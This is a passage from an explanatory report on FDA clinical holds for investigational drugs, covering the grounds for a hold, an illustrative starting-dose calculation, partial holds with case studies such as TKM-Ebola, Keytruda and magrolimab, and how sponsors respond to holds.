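The Massachusetts biotechnology association MassBio (2026) supported the pilot and argued that a well-designed QRI model could most help first-time sponsors with small teams. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, which represents cell and gene therapy developers, agreed that small firms may benefit most but feared that the pilot would favour larger ones with money and existing contacts. These views are compatible, since a service can be most useful to the firms least able to pay for it. MRCT Center proposed subsidies or vouchers. FDA said in August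 that it would choose sponsors of different sizes, which helps during the pilot but does not settle who can afford a QRI afterwards.

The National Center for Health Research raised a more basic objection, that FDA had not shown its thirty-day review to be a major barrier. This is true, but FDA largely agrees and aimed the pilot at the time before and after the review. The group made a stronger practical suggestion, that FDA publish current data on whether delays come from its own review or from incomplete submissions, and first try better guidance, clearer templates and more pre-IND consultation. FDA is doing some of this alongside the pilot, so it may be hard to tell later which measure helped.

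### Where the pilot stands

FDA announced the final design 22 days after comments closed, which left little time for steps that commenters had wanted before the launch. MRCT Center had asked for a draft of the operating details for public comment, and ACRO (2026), the association of contract research organisations, had asked for workshops with industry. FDA plans to judge the pilot by the quality of INDs, the number of phase 1 holds and information requests, how early problems are found, and the time taken to start trials. As of late October it had not decided how to measure these.

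Applications closed on October 30, and FDA aims to choose the participants by December 18, 2026. Its web page on the programme still named none in late November. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that the first INDs should arrive in 2027. MRCT Center thought the pilot would need at least one to two years, with several completed programmes per QRI, before FDA could draw conclusions, so useful results are unlikely before 2028. Those results will also have the same selection problem as the figures on pre-IND meetings, because sponsors volunteer for the pilot and FDA picks among them.

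## The grounds for a hold, including missing information

If FDA and the sponsor cannot settle a problem within the thirty days, FDA needs a legal ground to stop the trial. Section 312.42(b) lists the grounds. The text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) matches FDA's current summary, and it gives five grounds for a phase 1 trial:

- Participants face, or would face, an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
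- The investigators named in the IND do not have the scientific training and experience to run the trial.
- The investigator's brochure is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
- The IND does not contain enough of the information that section 312.23 requires to assess the risks to participants.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial excludes men or women who have the disease and could have children, because the drug might harm their reproductive organs or their offspring.

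The last ground, which FDA added in 2000, protects patients' access to a trial rather than their safety in it. It does not apply to studies in healthy volunteers or studies relevant to only one sex. A sponsor can also satisfy FDA by including the excluded group in another trial within a reasonable time.

The ground about investigators covers their training and experience but not their honesty, so FDA uses the unreasonable risk ground for dishonest investigators. Under FDA's *The Use of Clinical Holds Following Clinical Investigator Misconduct* (2004), credible evidence that an investigator seriously broke the rules or filed false reports can justify a hold where participants need protection. The hold may extend to other trials in which the investigator is directly involved. FDA wanted this power because its ordinary enforcement actions may take too long to protect people already in a trial.

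None of the grounds for a hold mentions manufacturing. Poor manufacturing is listed only as a reason for terminating an IND, which normally requires FDA to propose termination first and hear the sponsor's reply. In 1987 FDA explained that a manufacturing defect could still justify a hold if it put participants at unreasonable and significant risk.

In phases 2 and 3, the FDA can order a hold on any of the five grounds, or because the plan or protocol is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives".

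FDA can hold some kinds of study on additional grounds. It can hold an expanded access protocol, or a trial without informed consent, that does not meet the special conditions for allowing it. A longer list of grounds applies to any study that is not designed to be "adequate and well-controlled", the kind of study that the law requires as evidence for approval. FDA may stop such a study if it draws patients away from a controlled trial, if there is not enough of the drug for both, if controlled trials strongly suggest that the drug does not work, or if the Commissioner, the head of FDA, determines that the study would not be in the public interest.

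### The statute's test of unreasonable risk

Congress used slightly different words when it wrote the hold into law in 1997. Section 505(i), in the U.S. Code (2011), allows a hold if the drug "represents an unreasonable risk to the safety" of the participants. The FDA must consider the investigators' qualifications, the information about the drug, the design of the trial, the condition under study and the participants' health.

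These factors explain why the FDA might allow a drug in one trial and stop it in another. A very toxic drug may be a reasonable risk for patients whose cancer no longer responds to treatment, but it would be an unreasonable one for healthy volunteers.

The regulation is slightly narrower than the statute here because it requires the risk to be "significant" as well as unreasonable. A small risk that serves no purpose might meet the statutory test but not the regulatory one. This probably matters little in practice, because reviewers with thirty days are mostly looking for serious harm.

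FDA can impose a hold on some grounds without finding any danger, including missing information and, in later phases, deficient design. For these grounds it relies on the statute's clause allowing holds for other reasons set by regulation. The clause does not restrict what those reasons may be, which gives FDA a good deal of power. But FDA has to set them by regulation, so a reviewer cannot stop an IND for a reason the rules don't already include. Adding a reason ordinarily means publishing a proposal and considering public comments, as FDA did for the ground about excluded patients.

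### Why phase 1 review is confined to safety

Commenters in 1987 disagreed about whether FDA should review a trial's science as well as its safety. One, who wanted FDA to review the science in phase 1, called poorly designed experiments "by definition, unsafe". One opponent argued that it takes expert opinion to decide whether evidence of effectiveness is substantial, and that experts can rarely decide this before a trial begins. Another objected to interrupting a trial in which the sponsor may have invested heavily, unless there was a well-founded safety concern.

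FDA defended holds for poor design in the later phases by arguing that the law requires adequate and well-controlled trials for approval, and that the most efficient time to check a trial's design is before it begins. It thought it would be unreasonable to say nothing while a sponsor ran a study that could not support approval. It also said that holding a badly designed study spares people the risks of an investigation with no scientific or regulatory value. FDA said the words "clearly deficient" placed a substantial burden on the agency, which would keep it from stopping trials over trivial or easily corrected flaws.

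FDA argued that most phase 1 investigations never lead to a marketing application, and noted that later trials supersede the results of those that do. It also estimated that a group of changes, including fewer holds, would together save sponsors $4.9 million a year.

FDA's position is not entirely consistent. If people should not bear risks in a worthless phase 3 trial, they should not bear them in a worthless phase 1 trial either. The difference is practical, since a phase 1 trial exposes far fewer people, and reviewing the science of every early study would take time from reviews that matter more. This trade-off seems sensible, but it leaves the commenter's ethical objection partly unanswered.

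The IRB is supposed to fill some of the gap, since it must find that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. How well it does this is less certain. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) reports on a roundtable of companies, universities, patient groups and regulators held that March. It notes that IRBs at academic centres do not consistently have the expertise in toxicology, manufacturing and clinical science that phase 1 work needs. (Congress created the foundation to support FDA's scientific work, but BIO, the biotechnology industry association, paid for the meeting.)

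### Holding a trial because information is missing

FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, an older CDER handbook page, says the centre uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study can proceed without unreasonable risk. The words "cannot confirm" mean that FDA can stop a trial without showing that the drug is dangerous.

If one sponsor's rats developed liver damage at about the dose planned for people, FDA has evidence of harm and may conclude that the risk is unreasonable. If another sponsor never examined its rats' livers, FDA has no evidence that the drug harms anyone, but its reviewers cannot tell whether the planned dose is safe. They can recommend a hold for insufficient information, and FDA has to explain only what is missing and why it cannot assess the risk without it.

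A hold for missing information puts the burden of producing evidence on the sponsor, even though the trial may begin after thirty days if FDA does not impose one. Once a trial is on hold, the sponsor has to run the missing study or find the missing document at its own expense.

The missing-information ground resembles the rule for marketing applications, under which FDA must refuse a drug if the tests fail to show that it is safe, but it demands much less. An IND needs only enough information for reviewers to estimate the risk, even if that risk is high. A thoroughly studied but highly toxic cancer drug could easily meet this requirement, and FDA would then have to decide whether the risk was reasonable for cancer patients.

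### What counts as enough

The regulations don't specify how much information a file must contain. FDA's examples of inadequate files cover animal studies, product quality and the trial protocol.

The animal data must support the dose, the route by which people will take the drug and the length of the trial. FDA may also object if a sponsor relies on poor-quality toxicology studies whose results are hard to interpret, particularly if nobody followed up a warning sign in them. The international guideline M3(R2), final since 2010 according to FDA's *Phase 1 IND Guidance Documents*, is more specific. It generally calls for animal studies in two species and, for trials of two weeks to six months, studies at least as long as the trial.

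On product quality, FDA wants to know what people will be taking and whether it will stay the same during the trial. In FDA's examples, an impurity profile can support a hold as evidence of danger, if it indicates a potential health hazard, or as missing information, if it is too poorly defined for anyone to assess the hazard.

FDA's *Regulatory Flexibilities and Clarifications*, a table for sponsors planning a first-in-human trial, lists what CDER expects for small-molecule (conventional chemical) drugs. The sponsor should describe the active ingredient and its manufacture, give limits and test methods for purity, and provide stability data for the duration of the trial. Injectable products also need tests for sterility and contamination. The table also lists what FDA does not expect at this stage, including validation data for the test methods, an established shelf life and the final commercial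 form of the drug.

An inadequate protocol can also be grounds for a hold. FDA's examples are a trial that does not monitor for harms already seen with the drug, and a trial that gives all participants their first dose at the same time when the drug could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction. Dosing people one after another would let the investigators stop after the first bad reaction. Both are problems with the trial's design, which FDA can still review in phase 1 when it affects participants' safety.

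### An illustrative starting dose

Choosing the first dose in people shows how information missing from the file can make a risk impossible to assess. NIH's *Regulatory Knowledge Guide for Small Molecules* (2024) lists dose scaling among the things animal studies must support before a first-in-human trial. The example here uses an invented drug and follows the method in FDA's 2005 guidance on starting doses for healthy adults.

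1. Toxicologists give groups of rats different daily doses. The highest dose that causes no harmful effects is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight. This is the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL.
2. Small animals have more body surface for their weight than people do, and generally tolerate more of a drug per kilogram. FDA's conversion factors allow for this by relating weight to surface area. The factor is 6 for a rat and 37 for an adult human, so the equivalent human dose is 50 × 6/37, or about 8.1 mg/kg.
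3. People may be more sensitive than rats, and they also differ from one another. Dividing by a safety factor of ten gives 0.81 mg/kg.
4. For an adult weighing 60 kg, the starting dose is about 49 mg.

If the sponsor has not done the rat toxicity study, there is no NOAEL and the calculation cannot begin. The sponsor could still propose 49 mg, but reviewers could not tell whether that dose was cautious or dangerous.

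Information can also be missing when a study has been done. If the lowest dose tested was 50 mg/kg and rats were ill even at that dose, the NOAEL is somewhere below 50 mg/kg, but the study does not show where. If the rats took the drug for 14 days and the volunteers will take it for 28, the calculation still gives 49 mg, but no data support the last two weeks of dosing.

A missing second species can be more misleading because the calculation looks complete without it. Suppose a dog study would have found a NOAEL of 10 mg/kg. The factor for dogs is 20, so the equivalent human dose is 10 × 20/37, or about 5.4 mg/kg. The safety factor reduces that to 0.54 mg/kg, or about 32 mg for the same adult. The method normally uses the most sensitive species unless there is reason to think another is more relevant, so a sponsor with only the rat data would start about 50 percent too high.

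Manufacturing information matters too. If the batch for volunteers contains an impurity that was not in the rats' batch, the rat study did not test that impurity. In its table, FDA therefore prefers data on representative batches from both the animal studies and the trial.

In each of these cases 49 mg might be perfectly safe, and FDA would not have to show otherwise to order a hold.

Even a complete dose calculation can be wrong. In London in 2006, six healthy men became critically ill after a first dose of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. The dose was far below the limit set by the standard calculation from monkey data, but the antibody acted much more strongly on human immune cells than on monkey cells.

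For drugs of this kind, regulators often recommend starting near the minimum anticipated biological effect level (MABEL), the lowest dose expected to have any effect in people. In June 2026 FDA issued draft guidance on estimating that dose with computer models of how a drug acts in the body (quantitative systems pharmacology). The draft focuses on products for which FDA already recommends the MABEL approach, so it does not replace the calculation above for an ordinary small molecule.

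A very low starting dose also has drawbacks. According to the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a 2024 analysis of drugs that act on the immune system found that MABEL doses were often too low to treat anyone and made the rest of the trial longer and more expensive. Seriously ill patients may therefore receive a dose that has little chance of helping them.

### Evidence other than animal tests

Since April 2025 FDA has been trying to rely less on animal tests. It wants sponsors to make more use of what it calls new approach methodologies, which include computer models, lab-grown human tissue and "organ-on-a-chip" devices that mimic human organs. In March 2026 it issued draft guidance on validating these methods. Other drafts recommend fewer animal studies for many antibodies (December 2025) and certain cancer drugs (May 2026).

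Not all of these changes make it easier to start a first trial. FDA's first-year report, *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026), highlights policies that eliminated unnecessary six-month primate studies for monoclonal antibodies. Sponsors generally need studies that long to support extended dosing, not a short first trial, so most of this benefit comes later in development.

The FDA has proposed a change more relevant to first trials. BioCentury's *FDA proposing pathway to cut time to first-in-human trials* (2026) reported in April that validated methods could replace certain animal tests in the evidence for a phase 1 trial under the proposed pathway, which could take years to implement.

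In September 2026 FDA issued a direct final rule that replaces references to animal and preclinical testing in its drug regulations with the broader word "nonclinical". FDA said the rule imposes no new requirements and does not change its standards of evidence. A direct final rule takes effect unless FDA withdraws it because of significant objections, and FDA published an ordinary proposal alongside it in case that happened. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require much the same change.

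The missing-information ground therefore works as before. A sponsor may offer a test on human liver cells instead of a rat study, but it must still give reviewers enough information to assess the risk. In the example above, a cell test might find the concentration at which the drug damages liver cells, but it would not produce the 50 mg/kg from which the calculation starts. The sponsor would need a model linking that concentration to a dose in people, and would have to persuade reviewers that the model was reliable. If it failed to, the FDA could place the trial on hold for missing information.

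Roundtable attendees thought this risk was often high because FDA's toxicology and manufacturing reviewers have learned to default to animal studies. They reported that FDA had insisted on two species when sponsors proposed using one relevant species, even when the sponsor had extensive experience with similar products. They suggested training reviewers to presume that an application with laboratory and comparative biology data is adequate unless they can give a scientific reason for an animal study.

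That would shift some of the burden back to FDA. It seems reasonable for a drug that closely resembles others already tested in people, since reviewers would know what harms to look for and could explain why an animal study was still needed. It is harder to defend for a new kind of drug, because one purpose of a broad toxicity study is to find harms that nobody predicted.

### Which deficiencies lead to holds

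The available studies suggest that manufacturing problems often lead to holds. In fiscal year 2013, manufacturing was the most common reason for CDER's holds on new INDs, followed by clinical reasons and then toxicology. The reasons differed little between commercial and research sponsors, or between rare and common diseases.

In *An Analysis of Pharmaceutical Quality Deficiencies Responsible for Clinical Holds*, Chatterjee, Yang and colleagues examined over 1,000 INDs that CDER received between June 2016 and June 2021. The FDA study aimed to identify which manufacturing problems lead to holds and to help the agency develop a more structured review system. The abstract reports 147 commercial and 211 research INDs on hold and describes how the team classified their quality problems, but does not rank those problems.

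CDER received 1,410 INDs in fiscal year 2013 alone, so the "over 1,000" in five years must be a selection, and the figures do not show that FDA held a third of all INDs. The abstract does not give the number of INDs from academic researchers and from companies, so the figures also do not show that academic researchers are more likely to face a hold. It is unclear whether manufacturing problems caused all 358 holds or only some of them.

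The Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary of published studies lists the common deficiencies. For small molecules, they were a lack of assurance that the trial batches would remain stable, missing batch analyses, and insufficient quality specifications. For biological products, they were inadequate specifications for potency and purity, missing analyses of the trial batches, and inadequate steps for removing viruses. Manufacturing accounted for a smaller share, 21 percent, in a study of holds on cell and gene therapies from 2020 to 2022.

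Most of these are gaps in the evidence, not proof that a product was harmful. A drug whose batch analysis is missing may be contaminated or fine. Gaps are probably also easier to find in thirty days than subtle toxicology mistakes, which may partly explain why manufacturing problems appear so often.

Studies of holds also leave out the INDs that sponsors withdraw to avoid a hold. If sponsors are more likely to withdraw when they need a long new animal study than when they are missing a certificate, toxicology problems will be underrepresented among the published reasons for holds.

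Some common manufacturing problems may become rarer. FDA's table now states that a sponsor of a small-molecule drug may not need stability data from the batch it will use in the trial, because data from a representative batch can suffice. For a seven-day trial, the sponsor can provide correspondingly little stability data. Sponsors must still meet the stability requirement, but they have a clearer idea of how to do so.

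### How elastic the ground is

Critics can fairly complain that "sufficient" has no definition. Section 312.42 refers to the information required by section 312.23 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the last item on that list is any other relevant information that FDA requests and needs for its review. A reviewer who wants another study can therefore request it and then treat its absence as a deficiency.

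Reviewers also have some reason to ask for too much data. If a volunteer dies, people will ask why FDA allowed the trial, whereas few people outside the company will notice a trial that started six months late. The roundtable attendees observed that reviewers may receive more data than they need but rarely tell a sponsor to send less.

Sponsors make this worse by copying earlier applications. Attendees described companies that ran long toxicology studies in two species, which no guidance required, because a previous marketing application for a similar drug had included them. The attendees blamed the habits of both sponsors and reviewers. The foundation's report distinguishes between data that FDA requires and data that sponsors only assume it requires, a difference that sponsors and reviewers may stop noticing over time.

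The report also describes a case in which one observation in one animal led to a dose cap of one-tenth of the NOAEL, which the relevant guidance did not call for. If FDA applied such a cap to the human equivalent dose in the example above, the maximum dose would equal the starting dose, and the investigators could not raise the dose.

In another case, FDA was less cautious than the sponsor. It required a higher starting dose in a children's trial, reasoning that every patient should have a chance to benefit. Patients in the second and third groups developed reversible toxicity, and the trial then spent nearly a year on hold. Both accounts come from unnamed attendees at an industry-funded meeting, so they show what can happen but not how often it does.

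The rule's wording protects sponsors less on missing information than on trial design. FDA has to find that a phase 2 or 3 trial is "clearly" deficient in design, but it does not have to find that an IND clearly lacks information. FDA also accepted in 1987 that an omission from the investigator's brochure might be too minor to justify a hold, so it kept the word "materially" in that ground.

The missing information must still be necessary to assess the risks to participants in the proposed study. FDA cannot properly hold a one-week phase 1 trial for lack of evidence that the drug works or that it will stay stable on a pharmacy shelf for two years. If FDA wants another study first, the sponsor can reasonably ask which risk to these participants FDA cannot assess without it. The missing study is not a ground for a hold if the reviewer has no good answer.

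FDA must also justify a hold in writing, and the sponsor can ask it to reconsider. Published guidance helps the sponsor make its case, although it does not bind FDA and often contains words like "generally" and "may". The roundtable asked for more guidance, including decision trees showing the minimum data for each type of drug, and a regular anonymised list of common manufacturing deficiencies and how to fix them.

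The low share of INDs on hold could mean that FDA rarely stretches the missing-information ground, or that sponsors fear a hold so much that they send everything reviewers might conceivably want. A better test would be to compare hold letters with the guidance in force at the time and count how often FDA demanded something the guidance did not call for. Outsiders cannot easily do this because FDA generally keeps INDs confidential.

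Overall, FDA seems to have flexibility in how much evidence it can demand under this ground, but the purpose of that evidence seems fairly fixed. The power to stop a study in the public interest is much more open-ended. Read literally, it could cover many phase 1 trials, since few are designed to be adequate and well-controlled. But FDA does not seem to have intended that reading, because the other grounds in that list mostly concern studies that compete with controlled trials or continue after better evidence is available.

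Roundtable attendees also suggested that when FDA needs more information before anyone has taken the drug, it should issue a "notice of additional information requested" instead of a clinical hold. FDA's powers and the effect on the trial would be the same, but investors and hospitals would be less likely to assume that the drug had hurt someone. The suggestion is reasonable for a sponsor with a missing batch analysis. But the milder name would also cover a sponsor that had skipped an essential toxicity study, and that sponsor's drug may well be dangerous.

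## Partial holds on doses, groups and study arms

The FDA can stop part of a trial and let the rest continue. It can allow low doses but not high ones, or let current patients stay on a drug while barring new patients from starting it. A government might want similar options for AI models.

Officially, whether a hold is full or partial depends on how much of the work under the IND has stopped, not on how serious the problem is. A partial hold on a drug's only large trial could easily cost the sponsor more than a full hold on an IND with one small study.

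Companies often use "full hold" and "partial hold" more loosely and apply them to single trials. They may announce a "full hold" on one trial while their other trials of the same drug continue.

### How FDA words the restriction

A hold letter must give the specific reasons for the hold and the steps the sponsor has to take, so a partial hold works like a permission with conditions attached. Some of the possible restrictions are easier to see with the invented drug from the discussion of starting doses, which did not harm rats at 50 mg/kg and had a human starting dose of 49 mg:

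- FDA can cap the dose. The rats' harmless dose corresponds to about 490 mg for a 60 kg adult. If the sponsor plans to go from 49 mg up to 1,000 mg, FDA could let the trial begin but forbid doses above 490 mg until it has seen more data.
- FDA can cap the length of treatment. If the rats took the drug for 14 days, FDA could allow 14 days of dosing in people and hold the part of the trial that lasts 28.
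- FDA can stop new enrolment and let current patients continue.
- FDA can exclude an age group. Adults might start while adolescents wait for a toxicity study in young animals.
- FDA can stop one protocol, or one arm of a trial (a group of participants who all get the same treatment).
- FDA can allow the trials already proposed but bar later ones until the sponsor has met the conditions in the hold letter.

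FDA's CDER manual expressly allows a partial hold that bars a sponsor from starting another trial until it has satisfied FDA. This partly makes up for the thirty-day wait applying only once. FDA could let a trial in twenty volunteers begin on day thirty and still keep control over the larger trials that follow.

A partial hold makes sense only if reviewers can tell which part of the work is acceptable. If every batch of the drug may be contaminated, or volunteers are falling ill for reasons nobody understands, there may be no safe part to let through.

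### Easing a full hold: TKM-Ebola in 2014

FDA can also relax a full hold to a partial one. When a sponsor sends a complete response to a full hold, CDER's division director can keep the hold, lift it, or replace it with a partial hold that allows trials under specific restrictions. The acceptable work can then restart while FDA and the sponsor resolve the remaining issues.

The best-known example is TKM-Ebola, an experimental RNA drug from the Canadian company Tekmira. In early July 2014 the FDA put its phase 1 trial on hold because healthy volunteers had raised levels of cytokines, the signalling proteins that drive inflammation. Singh (2015) reports in *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern* that the FDA wanted to know why the levels had risen. Ebola was then spreading through West Africa, and no proven treatment existed.

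In August FDA changed the full hold to a partial one, which made it possible to treat infected people. Volunteers had tolerated single doses of up to 0.3 mg/kg without taking steroids beforehand. Repeated dosing of healthy volunteers remained on hold until April 2015, when FDA allowed it at a lower dose.

The drug would now go to people with Ebola, who had far more to gain from it than healthy volunteers, while reviewers had probably learned little more about the side effect in a month. Singh argues that partly lifting a hold is invaluable in an emergency because it avoids an "all-or-nothing" choice.

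Two patients treated with the drug in American hospitals recovered, but they also received plasma from Ebola survivors and intensive care, so nobody can say whether the drug helped. In 2015 researchers in Sierra Leone gave 14 patients a version adapted to the outbreak's strain, and stopped early because survival was no better than they would have expected without it. These results don't show that the FDA was wrong to ease the hold, since it had to decide before anyone knew whether the drug worked.

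### Keytruda in multiple myeloma, 2017

Keytruda (pembrolizumab) is a Merck cancer drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. By 2017 the FDA had approved it for several cancers, and Merck was testing it with standard drugs in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. That June Merck stopped enrolling patients in two phase 3 trials, KEYNOTE-183 and KEYNOTE-185, after independent monitors saw more deaths among patients taking Keytruda.

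In early July FDA placed both phase 3 trials on full hold. It also placed a partial hold on KEYNOTE-023, an earlier-phase trial, stopping only the group that received Keytruda with lenalidomide and dexamethasone, the combination used in KEYNOTE-185. The partial hold was as strict as a full one for patients in that group, who had to stop Keytruda just as patients in the phase 3 trials did.

In KEYNOTE-183, 29 patients had died in the Keytruda arm and 21 in the comparison arm. In KEYNOTE-185, the figures were 19 and 9. The arms in each trial were about the same size. The numbers are small, so chance could explain the difference in either trial, but both trials had more deaths in the Keytruda arm, and tumour responses showed no sign of a benefit that might outweigh the extra deaths. Neither phase 3 trial resumed enrolment.

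FDA did not restrict Merck's trials of Keytruda in other cancers, and doctors could keep prescribing it for its approved uses. FDA also looked at similar drugs from other companies. In September 2017 Celgene announced that FDA had placed five of its trials of durvalumab, a related drug, on partial hold and one on full hold. Patients who were benefiting in the five partially held trials could stay on treatment.

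### Azenosertib and magrolimab

Azenosertib, from the American company Zentalis, blocks a protein that cancer cells use to repair their DNA before dividing. In June 2024 the FDA placed a partial hold on three trials in which patients took the drug alone: a phase 1 trial in solid tumours and phase 2 trials in ovarian and uterine cancer. Two patients in the ovarian trial had died of presumed sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hold presumably included the other two trials because their patients faced a similar risk.

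FDA lifted the hold in September, about three months later. Zentalis had sent a complete response that included a safety assessment of the whole azenosertib programme, according to Onco This Week's *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Azenosertib Studies*. The chief executive said the company's confidence in the drug's balance of benefit and harm had been "unwavering", but chief executives can be expected to defend their companies' drugs. FDA's decision is better evidence, though it shows only that the agency thought the trials could safely continue.

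In early 2022 FDA stopped screening and enrolment in three phase 3 trials and two earlier-phase trials of Gilead's magrolimab, an antibody against blood cancers. Fierce Biotech's *Gilead's $4.9B oncology bet hit with partial clinical hold* reported that FDA had seen an "apparent imbalance" in adverse reactions between study arms. FDA let the leukaemia trials resume that April, but in August 2023 it stopped new patients from starting the drug in American trials for acute myeloid leukaemia. Gilead announced that the restriction also covered new patients seeking the drug outside a trial through expanded access, but that enrolled patients could continue and trials in solid tumours were unaffected. Citeline's *Gilead’s Magrolimab Hit With Third Clinical Hold, This Time In AML* noted that Gilead gave no reason for the hold.

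In February 2024 Gilead ended one of the leukaemia trials of magrolimab because the drug was not working and patients taking it had a higher risk of death. FDA then put all magrolimab trials in leukaemia and a related blood disorder on full hold. Some patients had kept taking a harmful drug for months under a partial hold that was meant partly to protect their treatment. FDA could not have been certain of the harm in August, and stopping the drug for everyone might have hurt patients if it had worked. But a partial hold that lets patients continue treatment benefits them only if the drug is at least as good as the alternative.

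### KITE-753, a voluntary pause that became a hold

Gilead's subsidiary Kite makes KITE-753, a CAR-T therapy, by engineering a patient's own immune cells to attack lymphoma. In May 2026, Gilead (2026) called the therapy's phase 1 safety results "encouraging". On October 29 it disclosed a partial hold on two trials in diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, an aggressive blood cancer. *Gilead reveals partial clinical hold on 2 CAR-T cell therapy trials* (Gibney, 2026) reports that the trials were initially under a voluntary pause and that the hold was meant to investigate safety. The outcome was not yet known when Gilead disclosed the hold.

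The May results do not necessarily conflict with the October hold, because a phase 1 trial is usually too small to reveal a rare side effect.

Companies often stop trials without waiting for an FDA order. In August 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb voluntarily paused its CAR-T programme zola-cel because of side effects, as Wu (2026) reported in *Novartis, Bristol Myers pause autoimmune CAR-T trials due to safety concerns*. A sponsor that pauses its own trial can decide when to restart it, which it cannot do under a hold.

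FDA's *Administrative Processing of Clinical Holds for Investigational New Drug Applications* (2026) lets CBER staff impose a hold without the usual attempt to settle the matter with the sponsor if the sponsor has reported stopping the study for safety and is investigating why. RAPS (2023), the professional society for regulatory staff, traced this language to a 2023 revision. The exception seems sensible, since the sponsor has already agreed that the trial should stop. A company might hesitate to pause early if it expects the pause to become a hold that it cannot lift by itself, though delaying would risk more injuries and probably a broader hold.

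### What a partial hold protects

Partial holds most clearly benefit patients who are doing well on a drug. A stop to new enrolment can let them keep taking it, as it did for the leukaemia patients on magrolimab, whereas a full hold would normally end their treatment.

Continued treatment also produces data that may help resolve the hold. If investigators suspect that a side effect appears only after several months, they can learn more by following the patients already on the drug than by stopping everyone. A dose cap lets them collect results at lower doses, which may show whether the problem depends on the dose.

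A partial hold also saves the sponsor time. Hospitals and staff can keep working on the permitted part of the trial, and the sponsor doesn't have to start over if FDA lifts the restriction.

### Biased data, slow enrolment and unclear scope

A partial hold can leave the trial it allows to continue with too few patients to detect a real benefit reliably. Suppose a trial is planned with enough patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect its sponsor hopes for. If enrolment stops for good at 60 percent of the planned number, that chance falls to about 58 percent in a simple comparison of two groups.

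The results may also become biased. Patients on the drug when enrolment stops have tolerated it so far, so their later results may make it look safer than it would be for new patients. In a trial where everyone knows who is taking the drug, news of a hold may lead patients to drop out, or doctors to report mild symptoms they would otherwise ignore. If the sponsor lowers the dose or excludes frail patients to get the hold lifted, the people enrolled afterwards will differ from those enrolled before, and statisticians may be unable to combine the two groups. Stopping one arm of a randomised trial is worse still, because it removes one side of the comparison.

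A dose cap can have the same drawback for patients as a very low starting dose. If the permitted dose is too low to work, the sponsor may also wrongly conclude that the drug is ineffective. A full hold would at least avoid that mistake.

Enrolment does not always recover when FDA lifts a restriction. Patients with advanced cancer cannot wait several months, so they join other trials, and hospitals may shift their attention to those trials. The sponsor may also have to amend the protocol and get new IRB approval before enrolment can resume.

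It can also be unclear whom a partial hold covers. An order that bars "new patients" might or might not include someone who has signed the consent form but not yet taken the drug. This matters particularly for CAR-T therapies, because weeks may pass between collecting a patient's cells and returning the engineered cells, and a very ill patient may not have time to try another treatment. FDA can avoid the problem by specifying the last permitted step, and Gilead's 2023 announcement referred to both screening and enrolment.

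FDA has thirty days to send its written explanation of a hold, and this delay makes a partial hold harder to follow. A sponsor on full hold knows at once that it must stop, but one on partial hold may have to run the permitted part of its trial for a month on the basis of a short call or email. A cautious sponsor may stop more of the trial than FDA intended.

### Counting partial and full holds

No one seems to regularly publish separate counts of partial and full holds. Sources usually give only a combined total for CDER's holds in fiscal year 2013. Celgene's five partial holds and one full hold concerned related trials at one company, so they are weak evidence of the general ratio.

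A count of holds would depend heavily on its rules. TKM-Ebola could count as one full hold, one partial hold or both, and the Keytruda decision could count as one hold or three. A total that combined full and partial holds would also treat a dose cap that barely delayed a trial the same as an order that took every patient off a drug.

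## How sponsors answer a hold and how holds end

FDA lifts a hold only when the sponsor has corrected the problem or otherwise convinced the agency that the trial can proceed.

### From the first call to the hold letter

The sponsor usually learns of a hold in a conference call and receives the full written explanation within thirty days. CDER lists any other comments reviewers have separately as "nonhold issues," so the sponsor knows which points it must address before the trial can go ahead.

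The sponsor can start work before the hold letter arrives. NIH recommends using the first conversation with FDA to learn as much as possible about its concerns and to ask whether patients already in the trial can keep taking the drug. The sponsor also has to tell IRBs, trial sites, participants and any partner whose contract requires notice. NIH then suggests discussing the planned solution with the lead reviewer before carrying it out; a sponsor that guesses wrong may spend months on a study FDA did not want.

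For a formal discussion, the sponsor can request a Type A meeting, which is meant for stalled development programmes and important safety issues. FDA aims to meet within thirty days of the request. It reached that target for only 114 of 144 Type A meetings in fiscal year 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, though not all of those meetings concerned holds.

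### What makes a response complete

A complete response has to address every deficiency in the hold letter but does not have to resolve them all. Suppose FDA has held the trial of the invented drug from the earlier sections because the rats took it for 14 days and the volunteers would take it for 28. The sponsor could address this deficiency by sending a 28-day rat study, cutting the trial to 14 days, or arguing that the existing data are enough. FDA might reject the argument, but it would have to give its reasons in writing within thirty days. If the letter also asked for a missing batch analysis and the sponsor sent only the rat study, the response would be incomplete and the thirty days would not begin.

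In its October 2000 guidance, FDA asks sponsors to print "CLINICAL HOLD COMPLETE RESPONSE" in large bold letters at the top of the cover letter and to send anything about nonhold issues separately. FDA gave itself up to thirty days to tell a sponsor that its response was incomplete. CDER shortened this to fourteen days in its 2018 manual.

If the sponsor sends more information after the clock has started, the review division can read it in the time left or restart the thirty days. A sponsor with one more useful result therefore has to decide whether sending it is worth a delay of up to a month.

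The 1997 law requires FDA to decide within thirty days on "any written request" to remove a hold, but FDA's 1998 regulation starts the thirty days only when the request comes with a complete response. This is a sensible reading, since reviewers have little to decide if the sponsor has sent nothing new, but it also means that FDA determines when its own deadline begins.

### The written decision

FDA can lift the hold, narrow a full hold to a partial one (as it did with TKM-Ebola), or keep the hold in place. It may keep the hold because the response did not resolve the original deficiencies or revealed new ones. If FDA asks for a longer rat study and the study finds kidney damage, the sponsor has done what FDA asked and is still on hold. The rules do not limit the number of rounds of response and review.

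During a hold, the burden is on the sponsor, and the trial stays stopped even if FDA misses its deadline to respond. Reviewers who expect to miss that deadline must contact the sponsor, discuss their progress and record why they are late.

It makes sense to keep the trial stopped in the meantime because FDA has by now identified a specific danger or gap in the evidence. If a late review let the trial begin anyway, volunteers could suffer a harm FDA had predicted. The drawback is that a late answer hurts the sponsor much more than it hurts FDA.

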